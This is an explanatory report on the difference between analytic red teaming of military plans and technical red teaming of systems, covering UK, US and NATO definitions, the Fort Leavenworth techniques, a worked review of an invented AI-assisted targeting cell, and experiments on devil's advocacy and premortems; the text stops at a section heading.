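# Analytic red teaming of military plans and technical red teaming of systems

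## Two activities called red teaming

Red teaming means assigning people to challenge their own organisation's plans, equipment, computer networks or beliefs about an enemy. Armed forces use the name for two activities that have little in common from day to day. An analytic red team challenges a plan by looking for assumptions that may be false, steps that do not follow and alternatives that the planners passed over. It reports to the commander who has to decide. With the owner's permission, a technical red team attacks a network, weapon, program or AI model as an adversary might, so that the owner learns of the weaknesses before an adversary does.

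A commander who hears that a new way of working "has been red-teamed" therefore learns little about what was examined. A few experienced officers may have spent a week questioning the plan's logic without touching the software, or a team of hackers may have broken into the software without reading the plan. Either group may have done excellent work, but the commander could mistake one kind of examination for the other and go ahead without realizing that nobody has examined part of the undertaking.

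The two activities have long been confused. *Don't box in the red team* (2012), an article in the Armed Forces Journal, lists teams that practise physical break-ins, teams that make projections or emulate someone else, and teams that work in cyberspace, and treats them all as valid kinds of red team. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) quotes a definition of red teaming that includes "simulations, vulnerability probes, and alternative analysis". Oren also found that the US Air Force's main publication on operations has only two paragraphs on red teams, which it describes as representing the enemy, while a Marine Corps planning manual mentions red teaming 61 times.

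In the United States the balance between the two activities has shifted. The Army opened a school for analytic red teaming in 2004, after the planning failures of the Iraq invasion, and closed it in 2021. Gerber, who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, argues in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026) that the phrase has since become "more branding than practice". Cyber units still use it for tests of network defences. Many commands kept a group that plays the enemy but gave up the standing team that questioned their own reasoning. Garri Hendell adds in *Farewell to the US Army's Red Team* (2026), in the Australian defence journal The Forge, that the Army removed its designated red team posts from divisions in September 2025. An American officer who hears "red-teamed" today is probably more likely than in 2012 to be hearing about a technical test, but this is an inference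 from which teams survived, since nobody seems to have counted how officers use the word.

### What the official definitions cover

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) gives the fullest set of definitions for the analytic activity. By its definition, people who red team work independently and use various "structured, creative and critical thinking techniques" so that someone else can make a better-informed decision or produce a sounder product. A red team is tasked with "subjecting an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge". Neither definition mentions computers or attacks.

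Earlier editions of the same handbook were about formal, separate red teams. The 2021 edition mostly emphasises a "red team mindset", in which ordinary staff habitually apply quick versions of the techniques to their own problems. The ministry made this change because formal teams take time to assemble and events often move too fast to wait for them. This makes the term ambiguous in another way, because a British plan may have gone through red teaming techniques without any outsider having seen it. The ministry still advises using a separate team for longer exercises where possible.

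Members of a red cell take on the viewpoint of an adversary or another important party. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that people often confuse a red cell with a red team. Its members may write the enemy's plan, predict the enemy's reactions, or play the enemy in a wargame. The *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019), from CART, a research centre at the University at Albany, defines a wargame as a simulation without real forces in which the players' decisions change the course of events. A red cell can do all this well without examining whether its own side's plan makes sense. This matters, Gerber explains, because a plan that rests on false beliefs about a partner's army, supply or politics can still do well in a wargame, since the game takes those beliefs as given.

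NATO uses the term "alternative analysis" instead of "red teaming". The British handbook quotes NATO's definition, the "deliberate application of independent, critical thought and alternative perspective to improve decision making". This resembles the British wording because NATO based its approach largely on an earlier edition of the British guide.

Technical red teaming has an American definition with legal and administrative force. *DoD Cyber Red Teams*, an instruction from the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024), describes a cyber red team as a group with authority to "emulate a potential adversary's exploitations or attack capabilities against a targeted mission or capability". The group must also point out vulnerabilities and demonstrate how they would affect operations, which takes more than a list of software faults. It might show, for instance, that a headquarters loses its picture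 of the battlefield when one server goes down. An analytic red team would ask whether the headquarters should depend on that picture at all.

### The Defense Science Board's typology

An older American scheme covers both activities. The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed the department's red teams after the invasion of Iraq. Its report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), defines a red team as any group that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programs or assumptions, and sorts red teams into three types.

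Surrogate adversaries behave as an enemy or competitor would, or at least look for what an enemy could do. The board's examples include the opposing force at the Army's training centres, teams that invent counters to future American weapons, and teams that try to compromise a computer system. Devil's advocates criticise the enterprise's assumptions, strategies, plans and concepts, and sometimes offer alternatives. The board's example is the 1998 commission under Donald Rumsfeld on the ballistic missile threat, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions. The remaining type is sources of independent judgement, such as advisory boards of senior people who act as a sounding board for whoever appointed them.

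In these terms, a technical red team is a surrogate adversary and an analytic red team is a devil's advocate. A red cell is also a surrogate adversary, so the board's scheme groups it with technical red teams, although a red cell may need no technical skill. An advisory board, like an analytic red team, offers judgement, but it may have no particular plan to critique.

The board also distinguishes three levels of red teaming. At the strategic level, a red team challenges assumptions and visions. At the operational level, it challenges force postures, a commander's war plan or the range of equipment the department is buying. At the tactical level, it challenges units in training or programs still in development. These levels roughly match the two activities, since analytic red teams usually criticize war plans, which is operational work, and a technical red team that attacks new software before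 it enters service works at the tactical level. But the board also expects devil's advocates to examine individual programs, and it describes an Air Force team that assesses both concepts and technology and can run its own field tests. A war plan that relies on a new AI program belongs to two levels at once, so one team might review the plan and another test the program, with no one responsible for how the plan uses the program.

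The table compares the two activities in their typical form.

| | Analytic red team | Technical red team |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | The assumptions, logic and alternatives of a plan or concept | A network, weapon, program or AI model |
| Access needed | Draft plans, the intelligence behind them, and time with the planners | Permission to attack, and anything from public information to full design documents |
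| Expertise | Critical analysis, military planning, knowledge of the adversary and the region | Skill in breaking that kind of system, knowledge of adversaries' methods |
| Output | A critique, often with alternatives, in time for a decision | A report of weaknesses, the methods that exploited them and the effects on the mission |
| Who must act on it | The commander and the planners | The organisation that owns or runs the system |

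Whoever sets up a red team can choose how much access to give it. The Defense Science Board describes a long-running Navy program that searched for ways to endanger American missile submarines, and considers access to the details of the submarine force vital to that program. By contrast, one of the Missile Defense Agency's teams consisted solely of British citizens, who had to learn what they could about American missile defences from foreign sources and unclassified American ones, without contact with the people building the system. A team with full access can find more, but its findings are weaker evidence of what an outsider could manage.

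Technical red teaming now has more formal standards of expertise than analytic red teaming. The National Security Agency must certify cyber red teams, and US Cyber Command must accredit them, before they may operate across the Defense Department's networks. The Army's school for analytic red teaming has closed, and Gerber describes the remaining teaching as fragments spread over service schools and online modules.

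The largest practical difference, shown in the last row of the table, is what happens to the findings. When a cyber red team finishes, DoD requires the tested organisation to write a plan that states how and when it will correct them. The department's components must then record whether they removed, reduced or accepted each vulnerability. No such requirements apply to an analytic red team's findings. Gerber writes that these often reach the commander only as an optional briefing, and planners need not record why they set an alternative aside. An organisation may also leave a technical weakness uncorrected by formally accepting it, but someone has then signed for that decision.

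### Plans, courses of action and concepts of operations

Both kinds of team work on things that military staffs name with some care, and three of the names matter here.

A plan sets out who will do what, when, with which resources and for what purpose. It depends on key assumptions, which are claims that the planners treat as true and that must be true for the plan to work. Planners usually begin with several courses of action, which are alternative ways to carry out the same mission. In the US Army's seven-step military decision-making process, the staff develops the courses of action, plays them out against the enemy's likely responses and compares them. The commander then chooses one, and the staff turns it into orders.

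A concept of operations describes how a force will use its people, equipment and procedures to carry out a mission. Suppose a brigade has to cross a river. It could cross the northern bridge at night or ford the river further south at dawn, and each of these options is a course of action. For the northern crossing, the concept of operations might be that engineers secure the bridge, artillery covers the far bank and the tanks follow in single file. The plan adds timings, fuel, radio frequencies and the assumption that the bridge can bear a tank. A concept of operations may also apply beyond a single operation, as when a headquarters writes down how it will work every day with a new piece of equipment.

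A concept of operations is AI-enabled if it would not work as written without its AI component. A headquarters that uses a chatbot to tidy the minutes of its meetings could carry on without it, so its concept does not qualify. A case nearer the line is the system that Tucker (2026) reported on in June 2026, in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. "Agentic" means that the software carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. If a concept calls for new target options within seconds, it is AI-enabled, because no human staff could produce them that fast. If another headquarters has the same tool but its concept allows staff enough hours to do the work by hand, that concept is not AI-enabled. Classifying a concept therefore requires reading what it calls for and how much time it allows, as well as knowing which software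 it uses.

Staffs can also use AI earlier, while they are still working out what to propose. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examines one example, COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action (COAs) for a staff. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, expects such systems to speed up planning and reduce the staff's workload, but warns that staffs may rely too heavily on factors the software can quantify and leave out morale, chance and the enemy's will.

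Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which gathers, ranks or drafts material for a human who makes the decision. The concept is difficult to red-team because its success depends on the software, the people who read the output, and how much time the concept gives them to read it. Red teamers who attack the software can overlook the people, and those who critique the written plan can accept the software's performance without testing it.

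### The example cell

A targeting cell is the part of a headquarters that proposes what the force should strike. This report compares the methods using an invented targeting cell that is simple enough to analyze with basic arithmetic. Its numbers do not describe any real unit.

The cell has two AI components. One fuses imagery with written reports and nominates 300 targets a day. The other, a language model, drafts courses of action for the commander. Six officers check the nominations. Each officer checks 50 in a ten-hour shift, which allows 12 minutes per nomination.

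Those 12 minutes have to cover opening the file, looking at the images, reading the reports, reaching a judgement and recording it. The schedule has no slack, so if one officer falls ill, the other five have 60 nominations each and 10 minutes for each one. If all six are present but each loses two hours to meetings, they have a little under 10 minutes per nomination.

The cell's concept of operations is AI-enabled, at least for the nominations. Six officers who now spend their whole shift checking could not also search the imagery and reports for 300 targets a day. It is less clear whether the concept depends on the language model. Staffs wrote courses of action by hand before such models existed, and the cell could do so again if it had time, but not if the commander expects new drafts within minutes of a change on the ground.

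An analytic red team examining this cell might start by questioning the claim that an officer checks every nomination, asking what sort of check is possible in 12 minutes. A technical red team might start by trying to insert a false image or report into the stream.

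## How an analytic red team examines a plan

An analytic red team that doubts the example cell's 12-minute check can influence the plan only if someone with authority asks for a review and the findings reach the commander while the concept can still change. The British handbook and the ninth version of the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook* describe this work in the most detail. The university was the US Army's red teaming school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, and its staff insisted that the handbook was neither doctrine nor a checklist.

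### From the charter to the first reading

A review begins with a sponsor, usually the commander who will have to decide on the plan. The UK Ministry of Defence expects the sponsor to set the question, limit the scope, give the team authority to work and be ready to act on its findings. The American school also had red teamers work under a charter from the organisation's leaders. For the example cell, the team might be chartered to assess whether the concept can keep producing sound nominations at 300 a day for two months. It might be given five working days, interviews with all six officers and every draft of the concept, but not be allowed to examine the software's code. The commander would need to remember that limit when reading the report.

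The ministry considers six people ideal for a red team. A team of fewer than four starts to lack variety of thought, and in a team of more than eight, discussion slows and individuals contribute less. The ministry recommends mixing specialists, who can examine the technical parts of a plan, with good analysts who do not know the subject and may ask about things that specialists no longer notice. The leader needs enough standing that hostile planners cannot easily dismiss the team.

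The American school's undated leaflet *Red Teaming* places the team on the commander's special staff, the specialist advisers outside the main staff sections. Most members are officers, though senior sergeants and civilians can serve. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) stressed that red teams do not replace or duplicate the staff. So the team starts from what the planners have written and may suggest alternatives, but does not write a complete rival plan.

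The red team's early work is mostly reading. In what the ministry calls a quality of information check, the team lists every source the planners used, confirms that they quoted it fairly, and looks for signs of bias or for large conclusions based on little evidence. In the example cell, the team would find that the planners got the 12-minute figure by dividing the hours in the staffing table by the number of nominations, without timing any officer at work.

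The team can then map the argument. Members write each conclusion, deduction, assertion and assumption on a separate slip of paper, then work backwards from the final conclusion, placing each slip under the one it supports. A deduction with nothing under it is a gap in the argument. A slip that connects to nothing is either redundant or a point that the planners forgot to address. For example, mapping the argument "An officer checks every nomination, so every nomination is sound" exposes the unstated assumption that the officer's check catches every unsound nomination.

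### Where the review enters the planning

In May 2016 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a nonbinding note, Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, *Command Red Team*. Inside Defense quotes its purpose as giving guidance on using such a team in "joint planning, analysis, and decision making". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the Joint Chiefs wanted red teams to be separate from the main planners and also "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate from the intelligence function". Even when a red team and the intelligence staff study the same problem, different people should approve their products, so that the pressures that shaped the intelligence estimate don't also shape the criticism of it.

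In practice, however, Oren finds that most American red teams still sit in intelligence sections. An older edition of the Fort Leavenworth handbook, quoted by the website OODA Loop, places the combatant commands' red teams inside their Joint Intelligence Operations Centers. An intelligence chief may therefore supervise both the intelligence estimate and the red team that critiques it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff later added an appendix on red teams to *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0), the publication that sets out how American headquarters plan joint operations. According to War on the Rocks, both the appendix and the main text encouraged commanders to use red teams for independent review, which left the choice to the commander.

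The Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, mentions red teaming ten times in more than 400 pages, by Oren's count. It places qualified people in higher headquarters and has them help frame the problem and take part in the wargame. Oren wants them involved in all seven steps of the military decision-making process. Australian planners have even less guidance. According to another article in The Forge, British, American and NATO doctrine promotes red teaming when a staff analyses its courses of action, but the equivalent step of the Australian process omits it.

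Timing matters because a red team has little to examine if it arrives too early and must ask the commander to undo a decision if it arrives too late. The school's techniques suggest a workable schedule. The team checks key assumptions at the start of planning, before a false one has wasted much effort. It holds a premortem just before the wargame, on one chosen course of action or on all of them. It can also run a longer analysis while the staff continues writing.

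### The school's four principles

The Fort Leavenworth school built its teaching on four principles, each of which answers a different explanation of why competent staffs write bad plans.

The school reasoned that people cannot correct for beliefs they have never noticed in themselves, so it taught self-awareness and reflection. Students kept a daily journal, told classmates their life stories in an exercise called "Who Am I?", and studied their own temperaments with a commercial scheme that sorts people into four colours.

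Fostering cultural empathy extends the idea to other groups, including allies and enemies. The usual tool is Four Ways of Seeing, in which the team writes down how each side sees itself and how it sees the other. Oren credits this kind of reasoning with the success of Operation Fortitude in 1944, when the Allies kept German forces near Calais by inventing an army under General Patton. American planners had worked out what German leaders already believed about the Allies and gave them information that reinforced those beliefs.

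Groupthink mitigation and decision support deals with how rank and personality affect a meeting. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" for the pressure on members of a close group to agree. The school's remedies are mostly procedural. Everyone writes before anyone talks, the most junior person speaks first, and people hand in ideas on unsigned cards so the group judges each idea without knowing whose it is.

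Applied critical thinking is probably the principle most outsiders would recognise as red teaming. It means analysing arguments and analogies, challenging assumptions and producing alternatives. The school's instructors were especially interested in "cognitive autopilot", in which a staff meets a problem that looks familiar and applies the usual solution without checking that the problem is the same.

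### Five techniques

The school's handbook contains several dozen tools. Five of them cover most of what an analytic red team does to a plan.

The team starts a key assumptions check by writing the plan's central claim where everyone can see it. Members then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the claim to hold. For each premise they ask how confident they are and why, what could undermine it, whether it was true once but is false now, and how much of the plan would change without it. They strike out any premise the plan could do without. They number the rest, draw lines between those that affect one another, and begin with the one that has the most lines. Unstated premises are the hardest to find. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests looking for words such as "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown", which often mark an unacknowledged assumption.

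Assumption sensitivity analysis puts numbers on the same list. Each member writes on an unsigned card the probability that each assumption will prove correct, and the team averages the cards. In the school's example, eight people assess six assumptions and the averages come out at 75, 80, 82, 88, 90 and 93 per cent. Taken singly, these look fairly comfortable. But the plan needs all six, so the team multiplies them:

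0.75 × 0.80 × 0.82 × 0.88 × 0.90 × 0.93 ≈ 0.36

On these figures there is a 36 per cent chance that all six assumptions are true and a 64 per cent chance that at least one is false. (One line of the handbook gives 36 per cent as the chance that at least one is false, which is a slip.)

Multiplying is correct only if the assumptions are independent, meaning that whether one is true doesn't affect how likely the others are. In a real plan they rarely are independent. If the six tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all of them hold could be as high as 75 per cent, the figure for the weakest. If they fail on different occasions, it could be as low as 8 per cent. The 36 per cent is therefore a rough guide, and the ranking of the assumptions is probably more useful. The averages can also hide an important disagreement. An average of 75 per cent could mean that all eight people wrote about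 75, or that seven wrote about 84 and the one who maintains the database wrote 10.

In a premortem, which the school took from Gary Klein's book *Sources of Power*, participants read the plan and the leader tells them that it has failed. Each person spends several minutes alone writing down why. The leader then goes round the room collecting one reason at a time until nobody has any left, during which nobody may criticise, groan or roll their eyes. The group assigns each cause to an owner, who has to change the plan to deal with it, and rereads the list as the plan develops. Because the leader has already announced the failure, participants can explain it without sounding disloyal, as they might if they predicted failure in an ordinary risk review. In the British version, the group also asks what led to each cause, and keeps asking until it reaches a decision that the planners control.

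When a plan depends on a disputed question of fact, the team can use analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. The team looks for evidence against each hypothesis, because evidence for a favourite often fits its rivals too. It scores each item of evidence −1 if the item is inconsistent with a hypothesis and 0 otherwise, then multiplies the score by the source's credibility and the item's relevance, each rated from 0 to 2. In the school's example, the question is which of five suspects bombed a checkpoint.

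| Evidence | Weight | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 | Suspect 4 | Suspect 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sources saw suspects 1, 2, 3 and 5 watching the checkpoint | 1 × 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Local news quoted suspects 3, 4 and 5 complaining about restrictions on movement | 1 × 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A telephone intercept linked suspects 4 and 5 to buying detonators | 2 × 2 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
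| Total | | −6 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

Suspect 5 remains because no evidence counts against that hypothesis, but this does not prove it. The marks also depend heavily on judgement. Suspects 1 and 2 each lose two points because no newspaper quoted them complaining, though many bombers never talk to the press. The list leaves out the possibility that suspects 4 and 5 acted together. A low rating counts as zero, so a report from a source of low credibility adds nothing to the totals, however relevant it is. The matrix is useful mainly because it leaves a record, so someone who disagrees with the answer can point to the mark they would change.

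"String of pearls" is the longer analysis that a red team runs alongside the staff's planning. Each major task in the plan is a pearl, and under it the team lists the assumptions the task needs, the conditions it depends on and the effects it may have. The school defines these effects unusually, with a first-order effect being the physical result, a second-order effect how people feel about it, and a third-order effect what they come to think. The team lists chains of cause and effect separately, as "cascading effects".

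The school's example is disarming the population in Somalia. The physical result is that people surrender their weapons, and a planner who looked no further would count this as a success. People also feel humiliated because they can no longer protect themselves. When crime then rises, they blame the coalition for taking away their means of defending their families.

Once the team has filled in every pearl, it counts the entries. If 15 of 20 tasks depend on the same condition, the commander may need a branch plan, an alternative to use if that condition fails. Someone still has to read the entries because, as the school warns, the count gives them all the same weight, so running out of fuel counts as much as starting a civil war.

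### Fast and slow techniques in the British handbook

These exercises could easily take a team a week, and the British ministry doubted that most staffs would have that much time. The third edition of its handbook therefore adopted a "red team mindset". The ministry announced this edition in *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021), and it replaced a guide from January 2013. The ministry also saw other problems with separate red teams. They take up staff in overstretched organisations, planners may resent them, and an unscrupulous boss can use one to attack a rival's plan unfairly.

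Each of the fast techniques addresses a common mistake. When senior people dominate a discussion, everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and the senior people speak last. When a team has fixed on one definition of its problem, members rephrase the problem, broaden it, narrow it and reverse it. When a team is too sure of its plan, one member argues that the plan will fail and explains why.

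The slow techniques can take several hours and often examine the same questions in more depth. In the fast assumptions check, staff ask how valid each assumption is and what happens if it is wrong. In the slow assumptions review, they also ask what evidence supports it, whether it will go out of date, what circumstances would make it fail and how the plan would then have to change. They then rate each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. The slow set also includes the premortem and the analysis of competing hypotheses, and the ministry thinks a separate team does these best.

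The change makes red teaming less independent. The ministry concedes that arguing against one's own plan takes "tricky mental gymnastics". It also warns that a half-hearted devil's advocate can do harm, because people become more confident in a flawed plan that seems to have passed a test. The handbook opens with the Chilcot Inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war, and the ministry suggests that red teaming could have produced sounder analysis in that case. But it also describes government officials pressing the intelligence agencies for evidence of banned weapons. Staff who apply quick techniques to their own work seem poorly placed to resist such pressure.

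### A review of the example cell

Suppose a red team of six has its charter and has read the drafts. It writes the concept's central claim on a board: six officers, checking 300 nominations a day, will give the commander valid targets in time to act on them. A key assumptions check might then produce this list, with ratings on the British scale.

| Assumption | What could make it false | Linked to | Rating |
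|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The target database is current | Units move, buildings change use, and nobody has the job of rechecking old records | 2, 3 | Caveated |
| 2. Twelve minutes is enough for a check | Doubtful cases need a call to another unit | 1, 3, 4 | Unsupported |
| 3. The enemy will not learn what the software looks for | The enemy can see what the force strikes | 1, 2 | Unsupported |
| 4. All six officers work a full shift | Illness, leave and meetings | 2 | Caveated |
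| 5. The language model's drafts include every serious course of action | Nobody writes a draft by hand for comparison | None | Unsupported |

The 12-minute figure has the most links, so the team starts there. Suppose that one nomination in ten needs a half-hour call to another unit. An officer with 50 nominations makes five such calls, which take 150 of the shift's 600 minutes and leave 10 minutes for each of the other 45. If one in five needs a call, the calls take 300 minutes and the other 40 nominations get seven and a half minutes each. Neither the red team nor the planners know the true proportion. The team can ask the officers to keep a log for a few days, which takes little effort and would replace a figure from the staffing table with a measurement.

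Another problem is that some records in the database may be outdated. If 2 per cent of the nominations rested on such records, the cell would receive six bad ones a day. More time would not necessarily help an officer to catch them. If the software nominates a building because an old record describes it as a depot, an officer who checks the nomination against the same record will find no error. The team would therefore want to know whether the officer can see the date of the record, and whether any part of the check uses information that the software did not.

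The red team can describe how an enemy might respond, but not how soon. An enemy who notices that the force keeps hitting vehicles under camouflage nets can put nets over wrecks. The software would then nominate the wrecks, and an officer would spend 12 minutes on each one. The fake targets would also enter the database, which is why the team drew a line between assumptions 1 and 3. Finding out how quickly an enemy would work this out requires a test against people who are trying to fool the software.

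For the premortem, the leader asks the team to imagine that two months have passed, the force has struck a warehouse that families were using as a shelter, and the commander has suspended the concept. Everyone spends five minutes writing down why it happened. One member blames an old record, and another blames a week when two officers were ill. Someone writes that the real targets sat in the queue behind decoys, and someone else writes that each officer assumed the software had already ruled out civilian buildings.

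The team takes the old record and works backwards from the strike, as the British ministry recommends. The force struck the shelter because an officer approved the nomination, relying on a file that described a depot. Nobody had updated the file since the families moved in, because the concept sets no maximum age for a record. The planners decide whether to set one, and they could hold any nomination based on a record more than 30 days old in a separate queue until a new image arrives. The cell would then clear fewer than 300 nominations on most days, and the commander would have to accept that.

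If illness leaves only four officers at work, the time for each nomination falls to eight minutes, because the concept fixes the number of nominations and lets the time vary. The planners could instead fix the time at 12 minutes, but the four officers could then check only 200 nominations a day, and somebody would have to choose which 100 wait. If the software ranks them, a ranking error could put an urgent target at the bottom of the list, and no officer would see it that day. The red team cannot eliminate this problem, but it can ask the commander to choose between fixing the number and fixing the time before the concept goes into use.

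The team then reports to the sponsor in writing, in person or both. The planners will probably see the report too, so the UK Ministry of Defence asks for criticism that is fair and impersonal but does not avoid hard truths. For the example cell, a page or two might be enough. The team could recommend timing the checks, setting a maximum age for records and allotting a fixed number of minutes to each nomination, and name the cost of each change and the person who would make it. The report should also state that the team never measured how often the software is wrong, since the charter put the code out of scope and the team ran no trials.

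### What became of the Army's programme

The Fort Leavenworth school grew out of the recommendations of an intelligence task force that the Army's chief of staff set up. Oren and Coffee or Die Magazine, which covers military affairs, date the school to 2004, while the school's own handbook gives 2005. According to an older edition of the handbook, quoted by OODA Loop, the Army at one stage had red teams at several levels down to the brigade combat team.

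In October 2020, reports appeared that the Army would move the school's $2.5 million budget to other priorities. The school closed in 2021. (Oren puts the loss of funding in October 2021, but cites a Forbes article from October 2020.) The Army was preparing for a possible war with Russia or China, and around the same time it decided to shut its Asymmetric Warfare Group and Rapid Equipping Force, both of which dated from the counterinsurgency years. Steven Bucci, a former Special Forces officer and Pentagon official, told Coffee or Die that closing the school was shortsighted because small wars remained far more likely than big ones. Bryce Hoffman, the first civilian to graduate from the school's course for red team leaders, called it the gold standard for such training.

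Hendell's explanation in The Forge focuses less on money than on the Army's missions. Red teaming won support when the Army had unfamiliar missions in foreign societies, and lost it when attention returned to large-scale combat. Units at home mostly recruit, train and prove that they can deploy. Those tasks have clear end states, so they have little use for someone whose job is to question assumptions.

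The Army kept red team positions after it closed the school that was its main source of qualified people. On 5 September 2024, three years after the closure, Oren searched the Army's staffing database and found 235 positions that called for a qualified red team member, across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. The database listed positions, some of which may have been unfilled. The number has presumably fallen since September 2025, when the Army removed the positions in its divisions.

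### Oren's case for red teams in battalions

Oren, an Army Reserve lieutenant colonel, wants the Army to do the opposite and put trained red team members in divisions, brigades and battalions. A battalion has about 600 soldiers and a division about 20,000, so this would bring red teaming much closer to the fighting than usual. Oren argues that staffs at these levels also write plans, share the same blind spots and recycle old solutions, and that their mistakes lead to deaths sooner. The red team members would come from across the staff, not just from intelligence.

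Cost is the obvious objection. Oren answers that battalions would need no new posts because red teaming would be an extra duty. The Army would add the qualification to existing jobs, such as plans officer and operations officer, but it would also have to reopen a school. The old school's budget works out to about $10,600 for each of the 235 positions. That is small by military standards, though training people for every battalion would cost more.

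The harder objection, which Oren partly concedes, is that planning may take longer with a red team, because the methods are unfamiliar and the staff has to split into smaller groups. A division may have days to spare, but a battalion in combat may have only hours. A premortem that improves the battalion's plan but delays the order could leave its companies too little time to prepare. The British ministry faced the same difficulty and responded with its fast techniques, which would probably suit a battalion better than a string of pearls.

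Oren's historical evidence is inconclusive. A retired brigadier general credited expert red team analysis with helping the 7th Infantry Division in Panama in 1989, 15 years before the school opened. The case suggests that careful study of an enemy is useful, but it cannot show what the school's training would add to a battalion staff.

Oren also considers whether AI could take over the job and concludes that the military is not ready for AI that plans on its own. The main evidence is a Marine Corps Reserve trial, published in July 2023, in which ChatGPT played the red team in a wargame. ChatGPT gave sensible advice early but no coherent overall strategy. Models have improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence of what they could do for a battalion today.

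The proposal also gives up some of the independence that the Joint Chiefs asked for in 2016. Oren wants red team members to work as planners throughout the process, and in a small headquarters the officer with the extra duty may have helped write the plan under review. That officer knows the plan well and can speak up at any point, but also has a stake in it and a boss who wants it finished. Battalions could restore some independence by lending each other their trained officers for an afternoon, if the lending battalion isn't busy with its own plan.

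## Whether analytic criticism improves decisions

Red teaming takes up a staff's time, which is justified only if the criticism leads to better decisions. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on three of the methods: devil's advocacy, the premortem and analysis of competing hypotheses. They measured how many problems people found, how confident they felt and, in one trial, whether they reached the right answer. None of the experiments described here followed a military plan to its outcome. The only evidence on outcomes is a small number of accounts of what happened to real red teams, mostly from people who served on them.

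### Assigned and sincere dissent

In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the earlier experiments on devil's advocacy in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) review of research on conflict in teams, his main result was that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

A later experiment resembled staff work more closely because its 25 groups had a complex, loosely defined planning task. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

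The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an assigned critic can replace a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tests this by changing only what participants believe about the critic. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from other people, though the experimenters had written them all. Two of these people agreed with the participant on a low sum. A third argued for a high sum, in the same words whether presented as sincere or as playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

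Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that people who heard an assigned advocate in an earlier study mostly thought of more support for the view they already held. Their own experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of assigned advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned position, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. People who heard the sincere dissenter did better than those who heard any of the advocates, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect, even when the advocate believes the argument. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says it is impossible to argue properly with someone who is pretending.

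Nemeth's findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having none, while Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with a real dissenter. A staff whose members all seem to agree may well gain by appointing a critic, but it would probably gain more by finding the officer who already has doubts and making it safe to voice them. A chartered red team is always assigned to criticize, so it has the same handicap as an appointed advocate. Its sponsor could reduce that handicap by picking some members who already doubted the plan and by asking the team which objections its members actually believe.

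### The premortem

People who recommend the premortem often cite a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell and two colleagues. It found that people who imagine an event has already happened think of about 30 per cent more reasons for it. Gary Klein, who popularised the technique, later described this as a 30 per cent gain in the ability to identify reasons correctly. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment counted the reasons but did not assess their quality.

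*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) reported the first direct test. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, using one of five methods. Imagining that the plan had failed (a premortem) lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The experiment did not test whether the plan was sound, so the results do not show whether the drop in confidence was justified.

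A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, is better evidence for a military reader. It randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. The setting partly resembled a real staff meeting, since the teams had a deadline, a technical plan and colleagues to persuade. A panel of senior faculty scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Teams that ran a premortem found more risks that scored well on both than teams that brainstormed, and they proposed better changes to the plan. They also found more of the rare, serious problems that had surprised the managers of the historical programme the exercise drew on. But a torpedo programme has no opponent who reacts to the plan, and the panel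 judged lists of risks without seeing any revised plan carried out.

Premortems may also encourage people to blame failure on things outside their control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four online studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But participants tended to blame the imagined failure on causes such as bad luck or the weather, and they did no more than the other groups to improve their results. They were individuals with small personal stakes, and the effect may be weaker in a team that makes someone responsible for each cause or, as in the British version, traces each cause to one of the planners' own decisions.

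### Analysis of competing hypotheses

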